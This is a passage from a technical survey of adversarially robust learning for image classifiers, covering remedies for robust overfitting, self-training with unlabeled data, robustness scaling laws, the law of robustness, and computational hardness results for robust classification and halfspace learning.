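Used alone, none of the alternatives beat early stopping, and combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Only additional unlabeled images gave a clear improvement. Early stopping can also mean giving up some ordinary accuracy, because the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best ordinary accuracy.

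Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from many points in training. In the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, it halves the bound on the generalization gap without changing the bound on the optimization error. The generalization bound shrinks because the average includes early weights, which have had less time to drift apart. Halving the bound doesn't imply that the measured gap also halves.

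Flatness penalties favor weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Yu and colleagues perturb the weights only for training images whose loss has become too small. They report that this eliminates robust overfitting and further improves robustness. The method works much like early stopping for individual images, since it keeps the network from fitting images even more closely when it already handles them well.

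Soft labels also keep the network's loss from reaching zero. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues in which soft labels from a second network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Chen and colleagues also used weight averaging, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

Some apparent remedies fail under stronger attacks. When Liu and colleagues tested methods with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, the ones that reduced overfitting all avoided fitting the hardest images, while some that emphasized those images were less robust than they had seemed. Error under attack remains high even with the successful remedies. In the 2020 experiments, early stopping lowered it by about 8 points on CIFAR-10, but the best checkpoint still misclassified 43.2% of test images.

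## Do more data and larger models close the gap?

Unlabeled images, the one remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, can help because part of robust learning needs no labels. A robust classifier must be correct at the original input, which takes a label to check. It must also give the same answer throughout the perturbation set $U(x)$, which a learner can check without a label by searching for a point where the prediction changes. Stability alone is not enough, since the classifier that always answers 1 is stable too. The hope is that a few labels make the classifier accurate and a large unlabeled sample makes it stable.

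In this section, $d$ is the number of input coordinates.

### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this idea on the Gaussian model, where one labeled example can be enough for an accurate classifier but a robust one takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. They used self-training, an old method in which the learner trains on the labeled examples, uses the resulting classifier to label the unlabeled inputs, and trains again on these "pseudo-labels".

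In the earlier case with 10,000 coordinates, noise of 6 and radius 0.25, the classifier built from one labeled example has an ordinary error of 0.3% and a robust error of 72%. It labels all five fresh inputs correctly with probability about 98.5%. When it does, the classifier built from the mean of those five has a robust error of 0.6%, the same as with five true labels.

Self-training also works with poor pseudo-labels. If a third of them are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, and the average is one third of the true mean, plus noise. A linear classifier's robust error doesn't depend on the length of its weight vector, so only the noise matters, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The learner needs roughly nine times as many inputs as with perfect labels.

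Carmon and colleagues scale the noise so that $n_0$ labeled examples give an ordinary error of at most 1/3. For large enough $d$, they prove that a robust error of 0.1% takes at most

- $4\,n_0r^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labeled examples, or
- $n_0$ labeled examples and $288\,n_0r^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabeled inputs.

For $d=10^8$, $n_0=1$ and $r=0.25$, the formulas give either 2,500 labeled examples or one labeled example plus 180,000 unlabeled inputs. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still holds, but the extra examples it requires don't need labels.

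The learner needs more unlabeled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only a fraction $\alpha$ come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, it needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs, and so $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total. If 10% are relevant, it needs 100 times as many in total.

### How many labels does robust learning need?

In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) answer this for any class, perturbation map and distribution. The number of labels depends on $d_U$, a version of the VC dimension for whole perturbation sets. It is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, however the inputs are labeled, some classifier in the class gives every point in each input's perturbation set that input's label. $d_U$ never exceeds the VC dimension and can be much smaller. For linear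 classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.1, $d_U$ is at most about 100 however many coordinates the inputs have, whereas the VC dimension with 3,072 coordinates is 3,073.

Their algorithm has the same structure as self-training:

1. Replace each classifier with a partial one that gives no answer at inputs where its output varies within $U(x)$. The VC dimension of these partial classifiers is $d_U$.
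2. Use the labeled examples to learn a classifier $h_1$ with ordinary error at most $\varepsilon/3$.
3. Let $h_1$ label a large unlabeled sample.
4. Run a robust learner for the agnostic setting on that sample and output the result.

In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the true labels, so its robust error on the labels from $h_1$ is at most $\varepsilon/3$. The robust learner comes within $\varepsilon/3$ of that, and the mistakes of $h_1$ add at most $\varepsilon/3$ more, for a total of at most $\varepsilon$.

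Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs order $(d_U+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ labels, which matches the lower bound. The number of unlabeled inputs it needs is the sample size of the robust learner in step 4. Attias and colleagues used the 2019 learner, whose sample size includes a factor of the dual VC dimension, but any better learner can replace it. With the 2026 bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri, and a best robust error of $\varepsilon/3$ on the pseudo-labeled data, the number of unlabeled inputs falls to the order of the VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon$.

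The total number of inputs, labeled and unlabeled, cannot fall in the same way. Attias and colleagues show that this total must be at least on the order of $s_U/\varepsilon$, where $s_U$ is another dimension of the class, between $d_U$ and the VC dimension. If $d_U=0$ and $s_U=1{,}000$, supervised learning takes on the order of 1,000 labels, while the number needed for semi-supervised learning doesn't depend on $s_U$. Ordinary PAC learning has no such gap between supervised and semi-supervised learning in the worst case.

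The saving is smaller on noisy data. If the best robust error in the class is $\eta$, order $d_U/\varepsilon^2$ labels guarantee a robust error of at most $3\eta+\varepsilon$. The factor is 3 because $h_1$ now mislabels a fraction $\eta$ of the inputs. The best classifier can have a robust error of $2\eta$ on the pseudo-labeled data, and the wrong labels add another $\eta$. For $\eta=5\%$ the guarantee is about 15%. Reaching $\eta+\varepsilon$ takes order $s_U/\varepsilon^2$ labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. With only order $d_U$ labels, no learner can guarantee a factor below 3/2 for every class. Whether any factor between 3/2 and 3 is achievable remains open.

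### Added images on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues used an image classifier to pick 500,000 unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They labeled them with an ordinarily trained network and then trained a new network with TRADES. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used images from generative models instead. All the results below are for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255:

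| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no added images (2019) | 84.9% | 55.4% | Gradient attacks |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 added images (2019) | 89.7% | 62.5% | Gradient attacks |
| Generated images only (2024) | 93.27% | 71.7% | AutoAttack |
| Generated and real images, largest run (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

The robust accuracy of 73.71% was a record in 2024, about 3 points above the previous best. Training used 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images. The 2019 figures come from weaker attacks than AutoAttack and may be too high. The robust accuracy of one competing model from that time fell from 57.4% to 52.9% when the attacker made 1,000 restarts.

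Self-training with the same 500,000 extra images, but with ordinary training in both stages, reached 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. Extra images therefore improve accuracy under attack only if the learner also trains for stability on them.

A second experiment tested how much the labels on extra data matter. SVHN has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 extra ones. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra images, and robust self-training still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most 1 point. The result fits the theory closely, although the extra images came from the same source as the test set, which is the ideal case for self-training.

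Larger datasets have not eliminated the loss of ordinary accuracy from robust training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and reports a substantial loss on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ setting.

### Scaling laws and the 90% plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven sources of different quality, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

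$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance, a score for how far generated images are from real ones.

With good images, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute is best used for about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the images. With the worst generator, the best split was about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the images, because poor images are less useful. By the same formula, the previous record network was too large for its dataset. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%, about 1 point more than the earlier network, which had 267 million.

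The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because an attack of radius 8/255 had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into a convincing picture of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

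The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but it rests on data from three people who knew the project and on an extreme extrapolation, from the roughly $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations used to train the best network to the $10^{30}$ estimated for human-level robustness. The finding about invalid images is sounder. It shows that, at the standard radius, the constant-in-the-ball definition requires the wrong answer on some attacked photographs, because it requires the original label throughout the perturbation set.

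### When more data hurts

More data can also lower a robust learner's ordinary accuracy by improving its estimate of robust error. In the threshold task without a gap, suppose the attack radius is 0.3 and the learner has only two examples, one at 0.1 with label 0 and one at 0.9 with label 1. RERM then chooses a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, whose ordinary error is at most 10%. With unlimited data, RERM minimizes the true robust error, which is about 60% for these thresholds. It therefore chooses a threshold of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, which has a robust error of 50% but an ordinary error of at least 30%.

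On CIFAR-10, the main danger is low-quality generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks overfitted sooner on images from worse generators, and that image quality limits how much additional images can help. This overfitting differs from the robust overfitting that occurs when networks train repeatedly on the same 50,000 images. Their networks trained on nearly every image only once, so they had little chance to memorize individual images, but they could still learn what distinguishes generated images from real ones.

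### The law of robustness

For ordinary training, a model with as many parameters as training examples can usually fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit takes about $d$ times as many. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest change in output per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. With high probability, every function $f$ in a class with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples below the noise level satisfies

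$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The labels are noisy, with average variance $\sigma^2>0$ given the input, and the mean squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of a random input is nearly constant. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere qualify, as do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
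- The parameters are not too large, and small changes to them change the output only a little.

The proof is simplest for random labels of $\pm1$ and a finite list of functions. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays so close to its average that it cannot be near $+1$ and near $-1$ on sizable shares of the inputs, and the rarer value has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. A given function therefore fits $n$ random labels with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, and the probability that at least one of $M$ functions fits them is at most $M e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters behaves like a list with $\ln M$ of order $p$, so a fit is unlikely unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

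CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the bound is $\sqrt{15.4}\approx3.9$ for a model with 10 million parameters and 1 for a model with 154 million. If images are rescaled to length 1, an attack of radius 8/255 moves them by about 0.06. With a Lipschitz constant of 3.9, the output can then change by at most about 0.25, which is too little to turn a confident $+1$ negative. With 50,000 parameters, the bound is 55, which allows a change of 3.5.

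These figures omit important constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives an explicit version of the law with a factor of $\varepsilon/512$, which reduces 3.9 to less than 0.01. With 50,000 examples, this version holds with 95% confidence only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.69, although the variance of labels between $-1$ and $1$ is at most 1. The law therefore describes how the required size grows but doesn't give a threshold for a particular network.

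The law of robustness also depends on isoperimetry for its strength. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary bounded distributions is of order $n^{1/d}$, and $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

Bubeck and Sellke nonetheless compare the law with experiments, in what they call a highly speculative calculation. They replace the number of pixels with an estimate of the number of directions in which images really vary. For MNIST, this predicts that robust networks need between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising until about 3 million. For ImageNet, the prediction is $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, about 100 times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial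 Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet. This is consistent with the law, but also with many other explanations.

Bubeck and Sellke's law does not apply to a learner that stops training before it fits the noise. They see this as a reason early stopping works in adversarial training.

### What smoothness implies for robust error

The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, and neither determines robust error on fresh data. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly tight by placing a smooth bump of the right height around each training input, which takes $n(d+1)$ parameters. The resulting function fits any labels while keeping a moderate Lipschitz constant, but it is zero far from the training data, so it does not generalize to fresh inputs.

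A robust classifier does not have to be smooth. In the threshold task with no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, a function that jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at 0.5 has an infinite Lipschitz constant, but its robust error at radius 0.05 is zero because no attack can move an input as far as the jump.

*Does Order Matter* connects smoothness to the robust generalization gap for squared loss. If the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$, the output of an $L$-Lipschitz function changes by at most $Lr$, so its robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+Lr)^2$, where $\hat R$ is its ordinary training loss. No function has an expected loss below the noise level $\sigma^2$ on fresh data. The gap is therefore at least

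$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+Lr\big)^2.$$

For $\sigma^2=0.25$, a training loss of 0.04 and $Lr=0.1$, the robust training loss is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16. Greater smoothness makes this minimum gap larger, because a smooth function that fits noisy labels also fits them under attack. On fresh data, the same inequality guarantees that robust loss exceeds ordinary loss only slightly when $Lr$ is small, but the learner still has to achieve a low ordinary loss by other means. The lower bounds on $L$ in *Does Order Matter* don't depend directly on the number of parameters, so they don't show that a larger network generalizes better under attack.

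### Tasks that need exponentially large networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study robust error on fresh data directly. Like Li and Li, they assume the two classes are well separated, and they also find that a network of modest size can fit the training set robustly, while some distributions require a network exponential in $d$ to be robust on fresh data. Their lower bound on network size holds even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the attack radius is arbitrarily small.

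A flat boundary can separate the classes and still be of little help for robust classification. In a simple construction, each corner of a cube in $d-1$ dimensions has one input placed slightly above or below it in the remaining direction. Inputs above have label 1 and inputs below have label 0, so the flat boundary at height zero classifies all of them correctly. But an attacker can push every input to height zero, so a robust classifier must give each corner the label of its input. With $d=21$ there are about a million corners, and their labels can follow any pattern.

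The lower bound applies to every model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, which includes ReLU networks. For such models the best robust error $R^*$ stays high on these distributions, so the 2026 guarantees, which are relative to $R^*$, are weak there.

Real images may have a simpler structure. If the data lie on a surface with $k$ dimensions, Li and colleagues prove that a network of size exponential in $k$ is enough, and that some tasks require a network that large. They conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than poor training algorithms, explains the low robust accuracy of practical networks. But the theorem is a worst-case result, and the scaling experiments are evidence against network size being the main obstacle on CIFAR-10 so far, since the network with 79 million parameters beat the one with 267 million.

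## When is a robust classifier too hard to compute?

More data and larger networks help only if the training algorithm can use them to find a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a modest sample can identify a robust classifier among a very long list of candidates, but testing the candidates one by one can take too long to be practical. A better algorithm might avoid that search. To prove that none exists, researchers either restrict the kind of algorithm or assume that some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. In this section, $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

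### How few examples are enough

The elimination argument assumed a finite list of candidates, one of which makes no robust errors. Bubeck and colleagues relax both assumptions. If the best of $N$ candidates has a robust error of $\beta$, a learner with unlimited time comes within $\beta'$ of it after order

$$\frac{\beta+\beta'}{\beta'^2}\,\log N$$

examples. For $\beta=5\%$, $\beta'=1\%$ and $N=2^{100}$, that is about 42,000 before constants.

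If the possible data distributions form a continuum, the learner can work with a finite list of representatives. A distribution is close enough to a representative if one can be turned into the other by moving a small share of the probability any distance and the rest only a short distance. The short moves reduce robustness slightly, since a classifier that is robust at radius 0.10 is still robust at radius 0.09 after every input has shifted by 0.01. If each class is close to the output of a neural network that generates images from random noise, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the generator times the number of layers.

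Bubeck and colleagues take this as evidence that a lack of data is not why classifiers are vulnerable. The evidence is weaker for photographs, because a realistic image generator has many millions of weights and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

### Learning from averages

Their hardness result concerns algorithms in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced. An SQ learner submits a function $\psi(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over the data distribution, with an adversarially chosen error of up to $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. For example, it can request the share of inputs that have label 1 and a positive fifth coordinate. About $T/\tau^2$ examples are enough to simulate $T$ such queries, so 1,000 queries at a precision of 0.01 correspond to about 10 million examples.

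Most standard learning algorithms fit the statistical query model, including logistic regression, support vector machines, and gradient descent, which fits because each gradient is an average over the data. Nearest-neighbor classification and Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations exactly, do not fit. Systems of linear equations over finite fields are the only known problems that need exponentially many statistical queries but have an efficient algorithm of another kind.

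### Two classes hidden in noise

Bubeck and colleagues build a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary way but hard for every SQ algorithm to learn robustly. The construction starts with two distributions on a line. For example, class A takes the values $-1$ and $1$ with probability 1/2 each, and class B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like standard normal noise, but every value in A is at least 0.73 from every value in B. Their fourth moments are 1 and 3, so a learner could tell the classes apart by averaging $x^4$.

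Giving A and B more values lets more of their moments agree. If A has 10 values and B has 11, suitable choices make the first 19 moments of both match those of the normal distribution. But the gap between the classes shrinks as more moments match, and is of order $1/\sqrt m$ when $m$ moments match. Adding a little noise then blurs the values.

The next step hides these distributions along $k$ random perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, an input's coordinate follows distribution A or B, depending on the input's class. Along directions perpendicular to all $k$, the coordinate is standard normal noise. A classifier that is given the directions measures the $k$ coordinates and checks which class most of them fit. To fool it, an attacker has to change many of these coordinates, which requires moving the input a Euclidean distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$.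 A suitable choice of $k$ and $m$ makes this distance as large a constant as desired.

A learner that does not know the hidden directions sees almost pure noise. If there is a single hidden direction in 10,000 dimensions and the learner examines the data along a random direction, the cosine of the angle between the two is typically about 0.01. With 19 matching moments, the classes first differ along the learner's direction in the 20th moment, which is about 650 million, and they differ by only $10!\times0.01^{20}$, or about $4\times10^{-34}$. The learner therefore gains information from a query only if it is aimed almost exactly at the hidden direction. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions that could be the hidden one, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them.

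Bubeck and colleagues then add a coordinate that is 0 for class A and a small number $\rho$ for class B. An efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier that uses this coordinate to classify unaltered inputs perfectly. An attacker with a radius above $\rho$ can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with only the hidden directions. On the order of $d$ examples are enough to determine a robust classifier, but any SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

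Although this result is restricted to SQ algorithms, Bubeck and colleagues expect, but cannot prove, that the task is hard for every efficient algorithm. Nearest-neighbor methods, for example, should need exponentially many examples, because the distances from an input to the two classes have almost the same distribution. They name hardness for natural distributions as the most important open question.

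### Cryptographic versions

A follow-up by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn covers all efficient algorithms, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes the task and one of its limitations. The task uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random string of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Inputs of class 0 are outputs of the generator with a 0 in front, and inputs of class 1 are truly random strings with a 1 in front. A classifier can read the class from the first bit unless an attacker changes it.

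The generator has a trapdoor, a secret that lets its owner recognize outputs. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists, but a learner cannot find it from examples. The trapdoor works only on exact outputs, though, so the classifier has to try every combination of bits the attacker may have flipped. For strings of 2,000 bits, there are about 1.3 billion ways to flip three bits and more than $10^{26}$ ways to flip ten.

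Degwekar and colleagues remove this limitation with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after limited tampering. (Repeating every bit nine times, for example, survives any four flips.) They also weaken the assumption. Their task needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and without which most of cryptography would be impossible. From a one-way function one can build a pseudorandom function $F_s$, whose values look random to anyone who lacks the secret key $s$. For a random string $x$:

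- An input of class 0 is a 0 followed by the encoding of $x$ and $F_s(x)$.
- An input of class 1 is a 1 followed by the encoding of $x$ and the opposite bit, $1-F_s(x)$.

Anyone who knows $s$ can classify the input correctly even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of its bits, by decoding it, recomputing $F_s(x)$ and comparing the result with the decoded input. If the attacker erases the first bit, a learner without $s$ has to predict a bit that looks random and does no better than chance.

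In this task an efficient robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. A small change gives a task with no efficient robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues replace $F_s$ with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing, whatever it knows. A classifier with unlimited time can still decode the input and compute the function. This version requires no cryptographic assumption, but there may be no efficient way to generate its data. One-way functions solve that problem because they allow a random input of the function to be generated together with its value.

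### A task that is easy to imitate

Robust classification can be hard to compute even when the data themselves are not too complicated to learn. Degwekar and colleagues construct such a task, in which a learner can efficiently generate new examples of both classes. Inputs of class 0 are random bit strings that satisfy a list of parity checks, each requiring the number of 1s among certain bits to be even. Inputs of class 1 are such strings with every bit flipped. On unaltered data, Gaussian elimination recovers the checks.

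The attacker flips a small number of random bits. Separating the classes then amounts to learning parity with noise, the problem of solving linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades without finding an efficient algorithm.

An efficient robust classifier exists because whoever created the task knows a set of parity checks that each involve only a few bits. Suppose the strings have 80,000 bits and there are 10,000 checks, each covering 31 bits, with no bit in more than 31 checks. Every check is even for class 0 and odd for class 1, because a class 1 string is a class 0 string with every bit flipped, and flipping 31 bits changes their parity. An attacker who flips 100 bits can change at most 3,100 checks. At least 6,900 checks keep their original parity, so a majority vote is always right.

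A learner can recover combinations of these checks from the data, but a typical combination covers about half of all the bits, so flipping one bit would change the results of about half the combinations. Finding the short checks among them is hard. A related task has no efficient robust classifier if the attacker can flip a constant fraction of the bits, assuming the noisy equations remain hard to solve even after unlimited computation on the code in advance.

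### Do natural tasks look like this?

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist. The proof applies the attack to examples from both classes. The two resulting distributions must differ greatly because the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient algorithm can learn to tell them apart. Earlier work shows how to build one-way functions from any such pair of distributions that is easy to generate.

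For each task, either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or the task can be used to build a cryptographic tool. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification could be used this way, and they suggest that researchers have not yet found the right algorithms for natural tasks.

This conclusion rests on intuition as much as on the theorem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a natural task that implied them would not contradict anything. The theorem also requires a single efficient attacker that reduces every efficiently learned classifier to chance, whereas attacks on real networks are usually tailored to the network and often leave its accuracy well above chance. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether the converse holds for attackers that adapt to the classifier. They also warn that their definitions are coarse,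 since any polynomial running time counts as efficient and a robust classifier must be right 99% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 results give some evidence that image classification is not as hard as the cryptographic tasks. In those tasks, an efficient learner does no better than chance however many examples it can process, whereas training on generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 74%. A milder computational barrier could still prevent efficient learners from reaching human performance. Some networks reach near-zero robust training error, but this does not rule out such a barrier, because networks can achieve that by memorization alone.

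### When attacks are too hard to compute

Computational limits can also hinder the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct a classifier that is vulnerable to an adversary with unlimited time but safe from every efficient one.

They start with any classifier that has a low ordinary error but is easy to attack by changing a few bits, and they attach a digital signature to every input. A signature scheme has a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, and no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the private key. Each input consists of the original data, a short signature of them, and the public key in an error-correcting code. The new classifier checks the signature. If the check fails, it reports tampering instead of giving a label, and otherwise it gives the same label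 as the old classifier. An attacker has three options:

- Changing only the signature leaves the data, and so the label, as they were.
- Changing the data requires a new valid signature, which an efficient attacker cannot forge.
- Replacing the public key with one whose private key the attacker knows would make forging easy, but the code ensures that this takes more changes than the attacker is allowed.

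For the earlier inputs of 10,000 random bits, 211 flips were enough to raise a 1% error to at least 50%. With signed inputs, an efficient attacker can achieve only about 1% error. An attacker with unlimited time can still reach 50% by finding the same 211 flips and trying every possible signature until one is valid. *Computational Concentration of Measure* showed that efficient attacks exist for inputs with independent coordinates, but the coordinates of a signed input are not independent.

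Some systems cannot refuse to answer, such as a car that has to react to a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore give a second task, with two labels and no option to report tampering, in which the error is near zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. By combining their construction with the hard learning tasks above, they obtain a task where a classifier that is safe from efficient attackers can be learned, but every efficient learner produces a classifier that an unlimited attacker can defeat.

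Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. One can write the question of whether a small change to a given input fools a given classifier as a logical formula whose solutions are the successful attacks. If attackers with unlimited computation succeed more often than efficient ones, then one can generate formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find. Robustness that holds only against efficient attackers therefore always depends on an unproven assumption about hard problems.

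Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification. Photographs do not come with digital signatures, and a signature would not help against an attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera takes the picture. Garg and colleagues' result does suggest that methods for certifying robustness, which assume an attacker with unlimited computation, might cover more inputs if they certified only against efficient attackers.

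### Halfspaces without noise and with random noise

Researchers understand the computational cost of robust learning best for halfspaces (linear classifiers). Without attacks or noise, linear programming learns them efficiently. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that efficient learning is also possible under attack if some halfspace has zero robust error and the perturbation set $U(x)$ has an efficient separation oracle. Given any point, the oracle either confirms that the point lies in $U(x)$ or returns a hyperplane separating it from $U(x)$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the oracle only has to check each coordinate.

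Their algorithm relies on the fact that the robust weight vectors form a convex set. If two weight vectors both give the right sign on a perturbed input, so does any average of them. The ellipsoid method, a standard way to find a point in a convex set, then works as follows:

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the solutions and tests the weight vector at its center.
2. The separation oracle helps to search each training example for a perturbation that this weight vector gets wrong.
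3. Any such perturbation rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the method continues with a smaller one.

The perturbation set doesn't have to be convex, because a halfspace that classifies every point in a set correctly also classifies the points between them correctly. The result therefore covers attacks such as rotating an image. Montasser and colleagues also prove that the oracle is almost necessary, since anyone who can efficiently compute the robust loss of a halfspace on an example can use that computation to build an approximate separation oracle.

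This guarantee does not extend from halfspaces to classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Without noise, these classifiers can be learned efficiently in the ordinary setting. But Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result that learning them robustly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is intractable, even if some classifier has zero robust error. The worst perturbation has a simple formula for a linear score, but finding the largest value of a quadratic over a cube is computationally hard.

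Random label noise makes halfspaces harder to learn robustly, but the problem is still tractable. When each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta<1/2$, Montasser and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose robust error is at most $\eta+\varepsilon$ for any $\ell_p$ attack. The guarantee requires the attacker's radius to be slightly smaller than the radius $\gamma$ that the true halfspace withstands.

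The algorithm minimizes a convex loss that cancels the effect of the noise. With the usual hinge loss, if 10% of labels are wrong, a halfspace with large correct margins incurs a large penalty on those 10%, so minimizing it discourages large margins even where they are correct. The modified loss becomes negative when the margin on the observed label exceeds $\gamma$, and it keeps falling as the margin grows, at a rate set by the noise level. On average, this decrease on the 90% of labels that are right cancels the growing penalty on the 10% that are wrong. The expected loss is then about 0.18 for every correct margin above $\gamma$, and it rises to 0.9 as the margin falls to zero. Minimizing it therefore pushes margins up to $\gamma$ without penalizing larger ones.

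### Arbitrary noise

In the agnostic setting, the wrong labels can follow any pattern, and finding the best robust halfspace is intractable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi therefore relax the goal in two ways in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) and *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). The learner's halfspace has to withstand only, say, 90% of the attack radius, and its robust error may be up to 1.1 times the best possible, plus $\varepsilon$. The results assume that inputs have length at most 1 in the attack's norm, so the radius $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

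With these relaxations, a proper learner for $\ell_2$ attacks takes time of order $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$, multiplied by a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the time is $d^{\,O(1/\gamma^2)}$, multiplied by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. The next table evaluates these formulas for $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, with every constant set to 1 and the polynomial factors left out:

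| Radius $\gamma$ | Examples needed, $\ell_\infty$ | Running time, $\ell_2$ | Running time, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 16 | $10^{14}$ |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 34 million | $10^{87}$ |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{349}$ |

The number of examples stays moderate while the running time becomes impossible.

In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a short algorithm that uses an online learner. The learner receives examples one at a time and makes at most $M$ mistakes if some halfspace classifies all of them robustly.

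1. Start with an empty list of examples and take the online learner's current halfspace.
2. With probability one half, stop and output this halfspace.
3. Otherwise, pick a random training example that the halfspace gets wrong under attack, add it to the list, update the online learner and go back to step 2.

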